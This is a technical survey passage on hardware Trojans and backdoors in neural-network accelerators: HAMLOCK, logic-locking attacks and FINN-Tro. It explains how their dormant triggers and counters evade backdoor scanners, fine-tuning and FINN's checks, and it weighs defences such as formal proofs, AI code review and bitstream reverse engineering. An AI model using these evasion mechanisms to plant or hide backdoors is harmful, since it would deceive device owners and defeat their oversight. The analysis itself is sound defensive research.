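MNTD, the other scanner tested, also flagged none. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MNTD, describes training one network to judge others by their outputs on a tuned set of queries, without reading any weights. The paper excludes hardware Trojans from the method's scope. Amgain and colleagues say MNTD failed because it looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. Since it judges outputs instead, it more likely failed because HAMLOCK's model gives nearly normal outputs.

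Other backdoors that wait for a second condition have had similar success. BadBone activates only after the victim adapts a downloaded model to a new task. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026), Neural Cleanse flagged none of the six poisoned models, while MNTD caught the larger ones with high probability and missed most of the rest. A dormant backdoor can evidently leave traces in a model's outputs. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) studied a backdoor that stays dormant until someone quantizes the model. Neural Cleanse failed on the full-precision version, but when it detected the backdoor after quantization, the patch it recovered closely resembled the real trigger.

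That suggests scanning the system as it will run. For HAMLOCK this means scanning the finished chip, which Neural Cleanse cannot do through inputs and outputs alone. Its search requires calculating how small changes to the image affect the logits. On the altered chip, the target logit jumps only after the activations pass their thresholds, so small changes that leave the activations below those thresholds do not reveal the jump.

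The Neural Cleanse and MNTD results are only limited evidence that splitting the backdoor helps it evade detection, because both scanners also missed DFBA, a conventional software-only backdoor used for comparison. The tests of input detectors, which judge individual images while the model runs, are more informative. Two of these detectors, IBD-PSC and TED, can examine the model's internals. The researchers scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random patched image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The two tools scored between 0.89 and 1.0 against DFBA, but between 0.47 and 0.51 against HAMLOCK's model without the chip. That model classifies patched images correctly, so the tools treat them like any other image with a small square on it.

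Two more detectors, STRIP and BBCaL, need only inputs and outputs, so Amgain and colleagues could test them on the complete system with the Trojan active. They still scored between 0.37 and 0.60. Dormancy can't explain these low scores, because the patched images were now producing wrong answers. STRIP blends the input with other images and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. Blending also dilutes the patch, which may bring the tuned neuron back below its threshold, but the paper does not investigate the cause. STRIP and BBCaL did little better against DFBA, with a best score of 0.63. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports that these tools catch an ordinary backdoor with the same trigger almost every time, but that is true only of the two detectors with access to the model's internals.

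### Why retraining and pruning leave it in place

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of images, removes backdoors by correcting the errors they cause. HAMLOCK's model makes no errors on patched images, so training is unlikely to change the tuned neurons much. The researchers also gave the defender patched images with correct labels, but the model already classified them correctly. Amgain and colleagues argue that this training reinforces the neurons' response to the patch.

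Pruning deletes neurons that are seldom active on ordinary images, on the theory that a backdoor uses spare capacity. A neuron that stays inactive until the patch appears would be an obvious candidate, so before this test the researchers adjusted the single-neuron version to make its neuron active on ordinary images too. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that HAMLOCK defeats model-level defences "without any adaptive optimization". The smallest circuit in the paper reads only a sign bit, which suits a neuron that is inactive on ordinary images. The version that survived pruning needs a larger circuit that reads the exponent.

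After these treatments, the single-neuron version still succeeded every time. HAMLOCK claims the same for all settings, but its own results for three neurons range from 89.5% to 100%. In a further test on ImageNet, the Democratic Training method reduced the three-neuron success rate from 97% to 90.1% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about six points.

### How small the circuits are, and what that proves

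Amgain and colleagues synthesised the two circuits with commercial design software and a 45-nanometre standard-cell library, which gave estimates of area and power. They report no manufactured chip, so the success rates with the Trojan appear to come from simulating the circuits' effect on each network.

The abstract gives overheads "as low as 0.01%" relative to the whole synthesised accelerator, a figure that depends heavily on which accelerator is chosen. Whichever network the chip runs, the circuits together occupy 71.3 square micrometres and draw 0.008 milliwatts for one neuron, or about 100 square micrometres and 0.0237 milliwatts for three.

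| Accelerator for | Total area (μm²) | Total power (mW) | Added area, one / three neurons | Added power, one / three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 | 186.70 | 0.003% / 0.004% | 0.004% / 0.013% |
| LeNet | 157,554 | 51.60 | 0.05% / 0.06% | 0.02% / 0.05% |
| VGG-16 | 95,044 | 0.70 | 0.08% / 0.10% | 1.14% / 3.39% |

The 0.01% figure is the power that the three-neuron circuit adds to the largest accelerator. The same circuit adds 3.39% to the VGG-16 accelerator. VGG-16 is a much bigger network than LeNet, but its accelerator draws very little power because the researchers built it to reuse a small amount of hardware many times. The attack is meant for products such as small accelerators in battery-powered devices, which could resemble the VGG-16 accelerator more than the ResNet-18 one.

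The abstract also calls the Trojan "undetectable", but Amgain and colleagues ran no hardware tests. They argue that functional tests would fail because a tester cannot try enough inputs to set off the trigger, and that power measurements would fail because the Trojan's overhead is smaller than the normal variation between chips. For the second argument, they cite earlier work, including *MERS* (2016), by Huang, Bhunia and Mishra. Bhunia also co-wrote HAMLOCK. *MERS* says that a few extra gates in a billion-transistor chip would be practically impossible to detect from the chip's supply current, but it is mainly about choosing inputs that make a hidden Trojan switch more often relative to the rest of the chip.

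Later work improved on those inputs. Lyu and Mishra, in *Efficient Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*, report that *MERS* typically raised a Trojan's share of the switching to less than 3%, while noise and manufacturing variation were 7% to 17%. Their own method increased the share about 30-fold and detected most of 1,000 randomly inserted Trojans. Their *MaxSense* (2020) reports a 62-fold increase over earlier methods. The first of these studies used small benchmark circuits from 1985 and 1989, and the tests ran in simulation, so the results do not show that a tester would find HAMLOCK. But they suggest that an overhead percentage alone cannot settle whether a tester would.

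### What the attack depends on

The trigger circuit has to monitor the right neurons. This is easy on an accelerator built for one fixed network, because each neuron's computation has a known place in the hardware. On a general-purpose accelerator, the compiler decides which processing unit computes which neuron. Amgain and colleagues assume that the attacker also controls the compiler and can assign the tuned neurons to the altered units. An owner who uses a trustworthy compiler may therefore disable the Trojan without knowing it is there. Installing a new model without the tuned neurons should also disable it.

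The number format is another restriction. Many accelerators for small devices, including the AMD DPU, compute with 8-bit integers, which have no exponent to read. The payload does not depend on FP32. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) altered the logits in accelerators with binary quantization in every layer. It is less certain that the trigger would work with integers. An integer circuit could compare an activation with a threshold, but quantization clips large values to the top of the range. If ordinary images also push the tuned neuron to the top, the circuit cannot distinguish them from patched ones. Amgain and colleagues did not test a quantized network, and they tested only image classifiers. Bhunia told Help Net Security that he expects the trigger to carry over to language models and that his group is working on such an attack.

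HAMLOCK's most useful weakness for a defender is that it changes the model's weights. A victim who trained the model and has the original can compare it with the deployed copy and detect even one altered neuron, provided that they can read the weights back from the device. Amgain and colleagues consider reading them back practically impossible for finished hardware, because the weights may be fixed inside the chip or loaded in a form the owner cannot inspect. If the device instead loads its weights from a file that the owner supplies and can check, the manufacturer cannot alter them unnoticed at that stage.

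For a downloaded model, the difficulty is obtaining a trustworthy original to compare it with. Microsoft researchers reached a similar conclusion about Lazarus, a software backdoor that changes fewer than ten neurons. AI agents asked to audit the weights could spot suspicious edits, but Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that reliable detection requires comparison with the unmodified weights.

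Someone who holds only the altered model could try a more targeted test than random images. For each neuron in the first layer, they could calculate the patch that excites it most, run that patch on both the chip and the software model, and compare the outputs. VGG-16 has only 64 filters in its first layer, so the test would be short. Amgain and colleagues did not try it. It should expose the simplest version, which uses a single neuron, but not the version that needs three neurons in different layers at once. It would also miss a Trojan with an additional condition. The researchers built one that required two patches together and describe others that could wait for a set number of inferences, such as the number a car would run in its first few years of driving.

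Bhunia recommends inspecting the manufactured silicon for added circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour during use. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) proposes accelerator hardware that filters inputs and cleans up suspicious activations, though it targets backdoors that lie entirely in the model. A manufacturer who adds the Trojan could also disable any monitor built into the accelerator. Checking the chip's results independently does not require trusting that manufacturer.

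### A backdoor from the wrong key

An earlier attack, which needs no altered weights or added circuits, exploits logic locking, a technique chip designers use to stop a foundry from copying their work. The designer adds key inputs to parts of the circuit so that it computes correctly only with a secret key, and withholds that key from the foundry. With a wrong key, the circuit makes errors on a fixed set of inputs. Many locking schemes keep that set extremely small, because frequent errors would help an attacker work out the key. In two well-known schemes, a wrong key of *k* bits causes errors on only 1 in 2^*k* inputs.

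Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, realised that a foundry could choose which errors to cause. In their scenario, the foundry makes extra chips, activates them with a selected wrong key and sells them on the grey market. They simulated an accelerator with one locked neuron and searched for keys whose errors coincided with the values that neuron takes for one class of image. In their largest network, the best keys reduced accuracy on the chosen class by an average of 74 percentage points and on the other classes by 1.7.

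Because the attack adds no logic, anyone inspecting the chip would see exactly the circuit the designer ordered. Comparing the model's weights with the original would reveal nothing either. But the attacker has far less control than with HAMLOCK. The trigger is an entire class of ordinary images rather than a special patch, and the attacker can choose when the error occurs but not its size. When Xu, Liu and colleagues tried to steer images to a particular wrong class, the probability of that class rose by only 1.15 percentage points on average.

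The attack is also easy to notice in use. With ten equally common classes, losing 74 points on one and 1.7 on each of the others lowers overall accuracy by about nine points. A buyer who ran a test on a few hundred labelled images would probably see the drop, and a breakdown by class would show where it came from.

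## A Trojan added by the compiler: FINN-Tro and design-time verification

HAMLOCK and the DPU Trojan both require an attacker who can alter an accelerator's design or manufacture. In the FINN-Tro attack, which Ahmed and colleagues published in September 2026, the attacker only needs to tamper with the software that turns a neural network into a circuit. The victim supplies a clean model and keeps control of its file and weights. The resulting accelerator works correctly for a set number of inferences, then gives wrong answers.

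### From network to circuit

FINN is an experimental framework from AMD's research division that builds dataflow accelerators for quantized networks. According to FINN's *Command Line Entry* page, a build has six phases. FINN imports the model, simplifies it, and replaces each operation with a hardware layer. It then sets how much of each layer runs in parallel and the size of the buffers between layers. In the fifth phase, it generates code for each layer, either in a hardware description language or in C++, which a high-level synthesis tool translates into hardware. Finally, it joins the layers, and AMD's design tools produce the bitstream.

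The attack takes place between the third and fifth phases. The tampered FINN marks the network's last layer and adds a trigger and a payload to that layer's C++ code. It doesn't change the model or the weights, so their hashes still match. Hashing the bitstream doesn't help either, because the owner has never had a Trojan-free bitstream to compare it with.

Ahmed and colleagues consider a rogue employee or a supply-chain attacker who controls some component of the FINN environment but never sees the victim's model or training data. Nearly every classifier ends in a layer that produces logits, so one tampered compiler could add the same Trojan to nearly every classifier it builds.

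### Two triggers and three payloads

The trigger counts inferences. The paper *Bomberman* calls this type of Trojan a ticking timebomb, in which a register counts events and a comparator activates the payload when the count reaches a chosen value. FINN-Tro has a periodic version, which corrupts every *N*th inference, and a persistent version, which corrupts the *N*th inference and all later ones. The payload adds a large number to one class's logit, subtracts a large number from it, or swaps the logits of two classes. If it swaps the logits for 3 and 7, the accelerator classifies a handwritten 3 as a 7.

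Ahmed and colleagues built all six combinations for two networks, a small one for MNIST digits and a 12-layer one for CIFAR-10 photographs. They set *N* to 5 and ran the combinations on a PYNQ-Z1, a development board with an AMD FPGA.

| Payload | Inferences affected | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accelerator) | None | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Add to class 3 | Every fifth | 76.20% | 69.80% |
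| Add to class 3 | Fifth onwards | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two classes | Every fifth | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two classes | Fifth onwards | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Subtract from class 3 | Every fifth | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Subtract from class 3 | Fifth onwards | 84.33% | 78.84% |

The accuracy losses range from 0.90 to 82.84 percentage points, and most of the differences follow from simple arithmetic. An accelerator that always outputs "class 3" is right about one time in ten. A swap corrupts two of the ten classes, and a subtraction corrupts one. The periodic trigger causes roughly a fifth of the loss caused by the persistent one, as expected when *N* is 5.

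The configuration with the largest loss would therefore make a poor covert attack, since users would soon notice that the accelerator gave the same answer to everything. The mildest one is more worrying because its loss of 0.90 points on CIFAR-10 is within the one-point tolerance that AMD allows when validating the DPU's successor. Even in this version, the counter only lets the attacker set how many inferences pass before the errors begin. The attacker can't choose which stop sign a car misreads, as they could with a patch, so the counter suits sabotage better than a targeted attack.

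### What the Trojan costs

The Trojan barely slowed the accelerators. Throughput fell by at most 3.5% on MNIST, from 737,655 images a second to 711,864, and by at most 1.5% on CIFAR-10, from 1,995 to 1,965.

The added circuitry is easier to see. The Trojan increased the number of LUTs by up to 6.7% on MNIST and 2.5% on CIFAR-10, and the number of flip-flops by up to 7.5% and 4%, respectively. The DPU Trojan added only 0.24%. FINN-Tro added up to 922 LUTs and 1,498 flip-flops to the MNIST design, partly because it has to collect all ten logits before it can change them.

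The power figures are weak evidence of whether a defender could detect the Trojan. Ahmed and colleagues write that power stayed within 9 milliwatts of the clean designs, although their table includes a difference of 11. Ten of the twelve altered designs had lower power figures than their clean counterparts. Extra logic does not save power, so these differences probably come from the design software arranging each circuit differently. The figures also appear to be that software's estimates rather than measurements from the board.

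Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the overheads make the Trojan hard to distinguish by profiling. This is true for an owner who has only the altered accelerator, because nobody knows in advance how many LUTs a new network should need. But FINN is open source, so the owner could build the same model with a trusted copy on another machine and notice an unexplained increase of 7%. Comparing the C++ code from the two builds would be better still, since the Trojan appears there in readable form. The paper does not consider this defence, which requires a copy of FINN that the attacker has not altered and the same version and settings for both builds.

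### Why FINN's own check misses the Trojan

FINN can check a design at several stages of the build. The user supplies a test input and its correct output, and FINN compares the design's output with the correct one. FINN's *Functional Verification* page describes three ways to run the design: in Python while it is still an ordinary model, as compiled C++ once its layers have become hardware code, and in a simulation of the finished hardware blocks. The last two include the altered layer.

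FINN's design-time checks still miss the Trojan because its counter never advances far enough to trigger it. Ahmed and colleagues explain that FINN tests a single input and resets the design each time, so every test is the first inference after a restart. A Trojan set to activate on the fifth inference stays dormant however often the user repeats the check.

The paper describes the single input as a limit of the software, but FINN's documentation only recommends using one, because simulating hardware is slow. The documentation also presents the check as a way to catch bugs and unsupported features, not sabotage. An attacker who controls FINN could also tamper with the check, although the FINN-Tro attack worked without this.

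Other tools test more thoroughly. *BitLogic* (2026), a framework for training networks that suit FPGAs, simulates the generated circuit on the whole test set and compares each output with the software model's. If the simulation runs without a reset between images, this check would catch all the FINN-Tro variants in the table. With a test set of 10,000 images, it would still miss a persistent Trojan that first activates on the 10,001st inference.

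### How long a test would have to run

A tester can run many more images on the board than in a simulation, because the board is far faster. Suppose the attacker sets *N* to one billion, which needs a 30-bit counter. The MNIST accelerator processes 737,655 images a second, so it reaches one billion in about 23 minutes. The CIFAR-10 accelerator processes 1,995 images a second and needs about 5.8 days. The board has to run that whole time without a restart, which would reset the counter.

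The attacker can double the length of the test by adding one bit to the counter. Filling a 40-bit counter would take about 17 days on the MNIST design and about 17 years on the CIFAR-10 design. But a longer counter also delays the attack. If a camera sends the accelerator 30 images a second, the counter takes more than a year of continuous use to reach one billion, and a 40-bit counter takes over a thousand years to fill. The tester only needs to cover the number of inferences the device will perform in its working life. Ten years at 30 images a second is about 9.5 billion inferences, which the MNIST design can run in less than four hours and the CIFAR-10 design in 55 days.

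The test needs only one correctly classified image from each class, shown in random order, because the counter does not depend on image content. A single image could miss the Trojan, because subtracting from the logit for class 3, for example, changes the answer only when it would have been 3. Periodic subtraction takes the longest to detect because it affects only one class in ten, so the tester must wait for ten activations on average. With *N* at one billion, that takes nearly four hours on the MNIST design and 58 days on the CIFAR-10 design.

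A shorter test can still be useful if the owner restarts the device often enough. The patent *System and methods for silencing hardware backdoors* describes a timer that briefly cuts the power at intervals no longer than the test the circuit has passed. A counter that resets at each restart can then never reach a value that wasn't tested. This protection assumes a predictable counter. Imeson, Nejati and colleagues study timers that fire at random in *Non-Deterministic Timers for Hardware Trojan Activation*. If a Trojan has a one-in-a-billion chance of firing at each inference, a test of one billion inferences has a 63% chance of triggering it, and restarting the device afterwards does not reduce the risk.

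Long tests almost never expose a Trojan that is triggered by a particular input. Ordinary images do not activate it, however many are tested, if none contains the attacker's patch. Random data would not help much either, because a long trigger pattern almost never occurs by chance. Ahmed and colleagues plan to add input-based triggers to FINN-Tro, which would make long tests almost useless against it.

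### Proving that the circuit matches the model

Formal methods can rule out both kinds of trigger because they reason about all possible inputs instead of testing only some of them. Jin, Farahmandi and Mishra divide the formal methods for finding malicious logic into equivalence checking and theorem proving.

An equivalence checker connects two designs to the same inputs and adds a circuit that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A solver, a program for logical problems, then searches for an input that produces a 1. If it proves that no such input exists, the designs agree on every input, including any secret patch. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method all the way from a model in the programming framework PyTorch to a netlist. The tool also found that two versions of a calculation agreed when the output had 8 bits but not when it had 32, because the hardware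 extended the intermediate numbers differently.

The calculation multiplied two pairs of numbers and added the results, so it was much smaller than a neural network. Counters are a further problem because EquivFusion handles a circuit that runs over many clock cycles by making one copy of its logic for each cycle, up to a number the user sets. FINN-Tro's MNIST accelerator finishes an image about every 136 cycles, so reaching the fifth image would take roughly 700 copies and reaching the billionth 136 billion. Zhu and colleagues designed the tool for arithmetic and exclude circuits dominated by control logic.

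Theorem proving avoids this limit through induction. The prover shows that if the circuit starts a step in any permitted state, it gives the correct output and also ends in a permitted state. The permitted states cover every value the counter can reach, so the proof fails if the output changes at a count of one billion, and nobody has to run a billion inferences to find the change.

The standard objection to such proofs, that they require months of expert work, is now much weaker. In *CircuitProver*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write proofs about hardware in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With the strongest model they tried, the system completed proofs for all 63 designs in their benchmark, averaging about eight minutes each. It did the same for four multipliers and dividers from real processors, which took between 4 and 49 minutes. The weakest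 model solved only 31 of the 63, so the method is likely to improve as models do. *Rtl2lean* (2026) also uses a language model to write Lean proofs, and notes that such proofs hold for any input and any length of run.

Size is still an obstacle. The 63 designs averaged 43 lines of source code, the largest of the four processor modules had 377, and Yang and colleagues did not attempt a complete accelerator. Their system also reads Chisel, a hardware language, whereas FINN-Tro is hidden in C++ code. Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the stated theorem. A language model wrote that theorem from an English description, and Yang and colleagues checked it and the translated circuit by simulating small versions. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem expresses the right requirement.

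Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) argue in *ADVERSARIAL* that formal verification can find Trojans only when the specification covers everything the circuit may do, which is rare. The owner of a FINN accelerator already has something close to such a specification, because the quantized network fixes the exact output for every input.

Accelerators that run many networks need a different proof, because the compiler sends commands to an existing circuit instead of generating a new one. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bolt, a tool that proves these commands compute the same result as the original code. The paper's hardest case was one layer on a speech-recognition accelerator, where the proof had to handle 29 loops nested up to seven deep. An engineer has to guide the tool and supply a formal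 model of the hardware. The proof applies to that model, so it would not reveal a Trojan that exists only in the manufactured chip.

Another approach is to prove the compiler itself correct. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes AI-written proofs for an ordinary software compiler. A similar proof for FINN would cover every network it builds, but it would not protect someone running an altered copy. Checking each finished circuit against its model works even if an altered copy built the circuit.

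### Trojans that appear after the last check

All of these methods examine the design before the final tool writes the bitstream, and an attacker may control that tool. *Malicious LUT* (2016) presents a Trojan that leaves the design formally equivalent to the source code until the bitstream is written and is always active afterwards. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) explains that the compromised tool first replaces some blocks with special versions that behave normally, then changes those versions as it writes the bitstream. Every intermediate file behaves correctly, so even a perfect equivalence check finds nothing. The attack's inventors demonstrated it with open-source tools for the small Lattice iCE40 FPGA.

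Ahmed, who later led the FINN-Tro work, developed a response with Wiersema and Platzner in *Proof-Carrying Hardware Versus the Stealthy Malicious LUT Hardware Trojan* (2019). They required the producer of a circuit to deliver it with a proof that it meets agreed requirements. The customer does not have to trust the producer and only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. Because the proof covers the bitstream rather than the source, the method caught the Trojan. It can alert an honest producer to infected tools as well as stop a dishonest one from selling an infected circuit.

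*On the Detection and Circumvention of Bitstream-level Trojans in FPGAs* (2022) presents both the defence and a new attack that defeats it, in which the Trojan stays dormant even in the finished bitstream. Checking a proof about a bitstream also requires software that converts the file back into logic. Such software exists for the iCE40, but AMD does not publish its bitstream format.

### AI review of source code

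Language models can also check a design for malicious logic without a formal specification or a clean design for comparison. PEARL, a system from the University of Missouri, prompts general-purpose models to judge whether code in the hardware language Verilog contains a Trojan. TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo reached up to 97% accuracy and DeepSeek-V2 about 91%. These 2025 results came from older models, and newer ones may well do better, but the test designs came from public collections that the models may have seen in training.

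Even with a score of 97%, most of the blocks a model flags can be clean when Trojans are rare. If one block in 1,000 contains a Trojan and the model classifies 97% of both clean and infected blocks correctly, it would probably flag the infected block along with about 30 clean ones. An engineer would have to examine all the flagged blocks, which is still much less work than examining all 1,000.

In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with ordinary verification tools, so that the system could test the model's hypotheses. They hid a Trojan in a small encryption circuit and asked VeriChat to analyse the source code. It found seven flip-flops that such a circuit should not need. It then read the exact three-byte trigger in the code and wrote a simulation containing it, which made the circuit leak its secret key through a status light. A tester without access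 to the code would have had to guess those bytes.

The final formal check is less convincing than the paper suggests. The solver reported a violation at the first step, but the trigger needs three bytes, which arrive one at a time. The solver presumably started from an arbitrary state in which the Trojan could already be active. Inductive proofs also start this way to avoid waiting for a counter, but the real circuit may never be able to reach such a state. The simulation is better evidence because it started from normal operation and activated the Trojan.

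Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that the researchers had planted the Trojan they found. It was also easy to find. Its trigger was only 24 bits long, so random test data would typically set it off in a fraction of a second, and its extra flip-flops stood out because engineers know what this standard encryption circuit should contain. FINN-Tro added far more flip-flops, but to a new design for which engineers had no such reference.

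The closest test on an AI accelerator is a case study in Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*. A system of AI agents examined part of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator. It identified a possible weakness in the module that receives configuration commands, wrote tests for it and ran 31 requests in simulation. The module forwarded 30 of them without checking whether the sender had permission. This was a missing safeguard in the published design, not a Trojan, and Hasan and colleagues say the risk depends on whether the rest of the chip lets an untrusted sender reach the module. The study shows that AI agents can analyse real accelerator code, but not that they can find deliberately hidden logic. Santana, Gyaase and Zheng (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs*, also looked for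 ordinary security flaws, and only in single-module designs.

PEARL, VeriChat and the NVDLA study all require readable source code, but ADVERSARIAL needs only a netlist. It learns which connections are common in a design and ranks the gates by how unusual their surroundings are, so an engineer can inspect the most suspicious first. Popryho and colleagues included counter triggers among its targets and ran it on designs with up to 9.87 million nodes. It cannot certify that a circuit is clean, and it assumes a Trojan's connections look unusual. Someone who runs FINN can obtain both the source code and the netlist, but a customer who buys a finished FPGA accelerator may receive only a bitstream.

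## Why an FPGA bitstream is hard to read

A customer who buys an FPGA accelerator as a finished bitstream has a complete description of its circuit, because the chip configures itself from that file alone. But the FPGA vendor has published only part of the format. To look for a Trojan, the customer has to work out which bits control which parts of the chip, rebuild the netlist from those settings, and then understand what many thousands of gates are for. Open-source projects have largely mapped the bits for older chips, and rebuilding a netlist is then mostly mechanical. Understanding the gates still requires experts to do much of the work by hand.

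### What the file contains

Most FPGAs hold their configuration in memory that loses its contents when the power is off, so they load the bitstream from a separate memory chip at every start-up. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, lists the bitstream's contents as metadata, control commands, cryptographic material, checksums and configuration data.

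*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) describes the bitstream layout for AMD's 7-series chips, the most widely studied generation. The FPGA ignores everything until it receives a fixed 32-bit synchronisation word. A series of short commands follows, most of which write a value to one of the chip's 20 documented registers, such as the one that verifies the checksum. The last of these commands begins by far the longest part of the file, which configures the fabric, the chip's array of logic and wiring.

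AMD documents most of the header but not what each bit of the fabric data controls. An outsider can therefore tell which model of chip a file is for, but not what the circuit does. Some bits are entries in the truth table of a LUT, and others set up flip-flops, memories or multipliers. Many control routing switches, each of which can join two fixed pieces of wire. A signal usually passes through several switches between one LUT and the next.

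### Recovering the map by comparing files

The vendor's design software will turn any circuit into a bitstream, so researchers can learn the format by changing one element of a circuit, generating the bitstream again and comparing the two files. For example, they might change the function of a two-input LUT from AND to XOR.

| A, B | AND | XOR | Bit in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Same |
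| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Changes from 0 to 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | Changes from 0 to 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Changes from 1 to 0 |

Three bits of the fabric data change. The one that falls from 1 to 0 must be the entry for A = 1, B = 1. The other two are the entries for 0, 1 and 1, 0, but the comparison does not show which is which. The entry for 0, 0 is 0 in both files, so its location is still unknown. A third version, with a function that outputs 1 only when A is 1 and B is 0, distinguishes the entries for 0, 1 and 1, 0. A fourth, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, locates the last entry. The checksum also changes every time, so the researcher has to disregard it.

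A researcher can map all 64 entries of a six-input LUT with seven bitstream files instead of 64. Seven binary digits allow 128 different sequences, so the researcher can give each entry its own sequence of 0s and 1s across the files and then search for the bit position with the same sequence. The same method can map many LUTs at once if every entry on the chip has a distinct sequence, although more entries require a few more files.

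Routing is harder because there are so many switches. *Insights into the Mind of a Trojan Designer* (Ender, Swierczynski et al., 2019) describes mapping a small chip from AMD's Spartan-6 family with about 5.5 million possible switch connections, and estimates that generating a file for each would take 381 days. But the switches come in blocks that repeat across the chip, and the bits for most blocks follow the same internal pattern. The researchers mapped all 3,461 connections in one block, then generated one file for each of the other 2,278 blocks to find its position. This took 21.5 hours in total, or 2.6 hours with eight parallel processes.

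Each connection depends on several bits and shares some of them with its neighbours, so a single bit set to 1 may fit several connections. Ender and colleagues' conversion tool rejects any candidate connection with a bit missing and picks the one that accounts for the most bits. Fewer than 1% of connections changed no bits, and the researchers recorded these as defaults. With this map, they recovered the routing of an encryption circuit, apart from its clock wiring.

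### How far the public maps reach

The method used on the Spartan-6 depends on software that lets a researcher configure one switch in isolation. AMD's old design suite, ISE, allowed this, but its successor, Vivado, generally does not. Project X-Ray, an open-source effort to document the 7-series format, gets around this restriction by comparing many designs. According to F4PGA's *Introduction* to the project, scripts called fuzzers generate a huge number of designs in which a given feature is either on or off, and the software looks for bits that change along with the feature. The researchers don't need to control the rest of each design, because unrelated bits will not match the feature's on/off pattern across enough files.

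X-Ray still relies on AMD's Vivado software to generate the files, and its fuzzers work only with version 2017.2, according to F4PGA's *Project X-Ray* page. Rebuilding the database takes so long that the maintainers recommend downloading a finished copy. The project was meant to let people design circuits without AMD's software, and doing so requires the same map as inspecting a circuit.

The earlier Project IceStorm covers the iCE40, a small FPGA from Lattice. Its developers chose the iCE40 because it has few kinds of component in a very regular arrangement, and they are "pretty confident" that they have completely decoded two sizes of the chip. They can turn bitstreams for these chips back into working source code. Karadağ and colleagues, however, write that neither IceStorm nor X-Ray is 100% complete, though they consider the two projects the only available and usable tools for recovering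 netlists from bitstreams.

Project Combine has extended the coverage since the review. It lists its bitstream data as complete for the iCE40 and for AMD's chips through the 7-series, but it has not started to verify most of these databases. It lists bitstream work as not started for AMD's three later generations, UltraScale, UltraScale+ and Versal. F4PGA's *Project U-Ray* is an attempt to document UltraScale and UltraScale+, but its lists of supported parts still read "TBD".

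The FINN-Tro Trojan described earlier used a PYNQ-Z1 board, which carries a Zynq-7000. This is a 7-series chip, so an inspector could use public data to decode much of the bitstream. The DPU that Warnecke and colleagues attacked runs on a Zynq UltraScale+, which is less well documented. The review includes papers that decoded LUTs and memory blocks on UltraScale+ chips, but none of them addressed routing there. Without the routing, an inspector could learn what every LUT computes but not how the LUTs connect, so they couldn't recover the netlist.

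### What "100%" means in the literature

Only 23 of the 187 papers in the review are about FPGAs. Karadağ and colleagues compare 16 attempts to decode a bitstream format, and in 13 of them the researchers claim or imply an accuracy of about 100% for at least part of the task. Many of these claims need to be judged in light of the circuits used to test them.

| Chips, year of paper | Tested on | Claimed accuracy |
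|---|---|---|
| Artix-7, 2018 | One adder for single bits | 100% (implied) |
| Artix-7, 2021 | A 3-bit adder | 100% |
| Three Microsemi families, 2021 | A 16-bit shift register | 100% |
| Virtex-5, 2021 | A circuit of 16 gates | 100%, but only 70% of connections joined up |
| Virtex-5, 2012 | A "medium-sized design" | 80% of ordinary switches, 14% of clock switches |
| Spartan-II to Virtex-5, 2013 | A JPEG encoder and signal processing | 91–97% of logic, 89–96% of routing |
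| Spartan-6, 2019 | Two small processors, an encryption core and benchmark circuits | 100% |

A 3-bit adder uses only a few LUTs and a tiny fraction of the switches, so recovering it perfectly is almost no evidence about the rest of the chip. The Spartan-6 result is more convincing because processors and encryption cores use many kinds of logic. But a design without a PCIe interface, which usually connects an accelerator card to its host, cannot test whether the map covers one. Karadağ and colleagues recommend measuring how much of the format has been recovered instead of how well one circuit was recovered.

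Eight of the 16 attempts used ISE, which AMD deprecated in 2013, and many of those eight attempts' methods do not transfer to current chips. Fourteen of the 16 worked on AMD chips, and one of those also covered Intel. The review suggests that other vendors offer researchers fewer public tools and less low-level documentation, which would make the imbalance self-perpetuating.

Few outsiders can check or extend this work because only two of the FPGA publications released an implementation. Across all of hardware reverse engineering, which also includes recovering circuits from fabricated chips and analysing netlists, the reviewers found 30 sets of published software or data and reproduced the key results of seven. Not all of the other 23 were failed attempts, since five were no longer accessible and only 18 papers had software that ran and results that anyone could test. All 20 available tools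 ran, though only six ran without trouble. Most of the failed attempts lacked the original test files or scoring tools, so the published results may well have been correct.

Several of the reviewers also develop HAL, a netlist analysis tool that the review praises. DANA, their group's method for finding registers, is now part of HAL, but it is among the results they failed to reproduce. Of the two FPGA tools, they could reproduce only the one from 2012, which has the lowest claimed accuracy in the table.

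### From bits to a netlist

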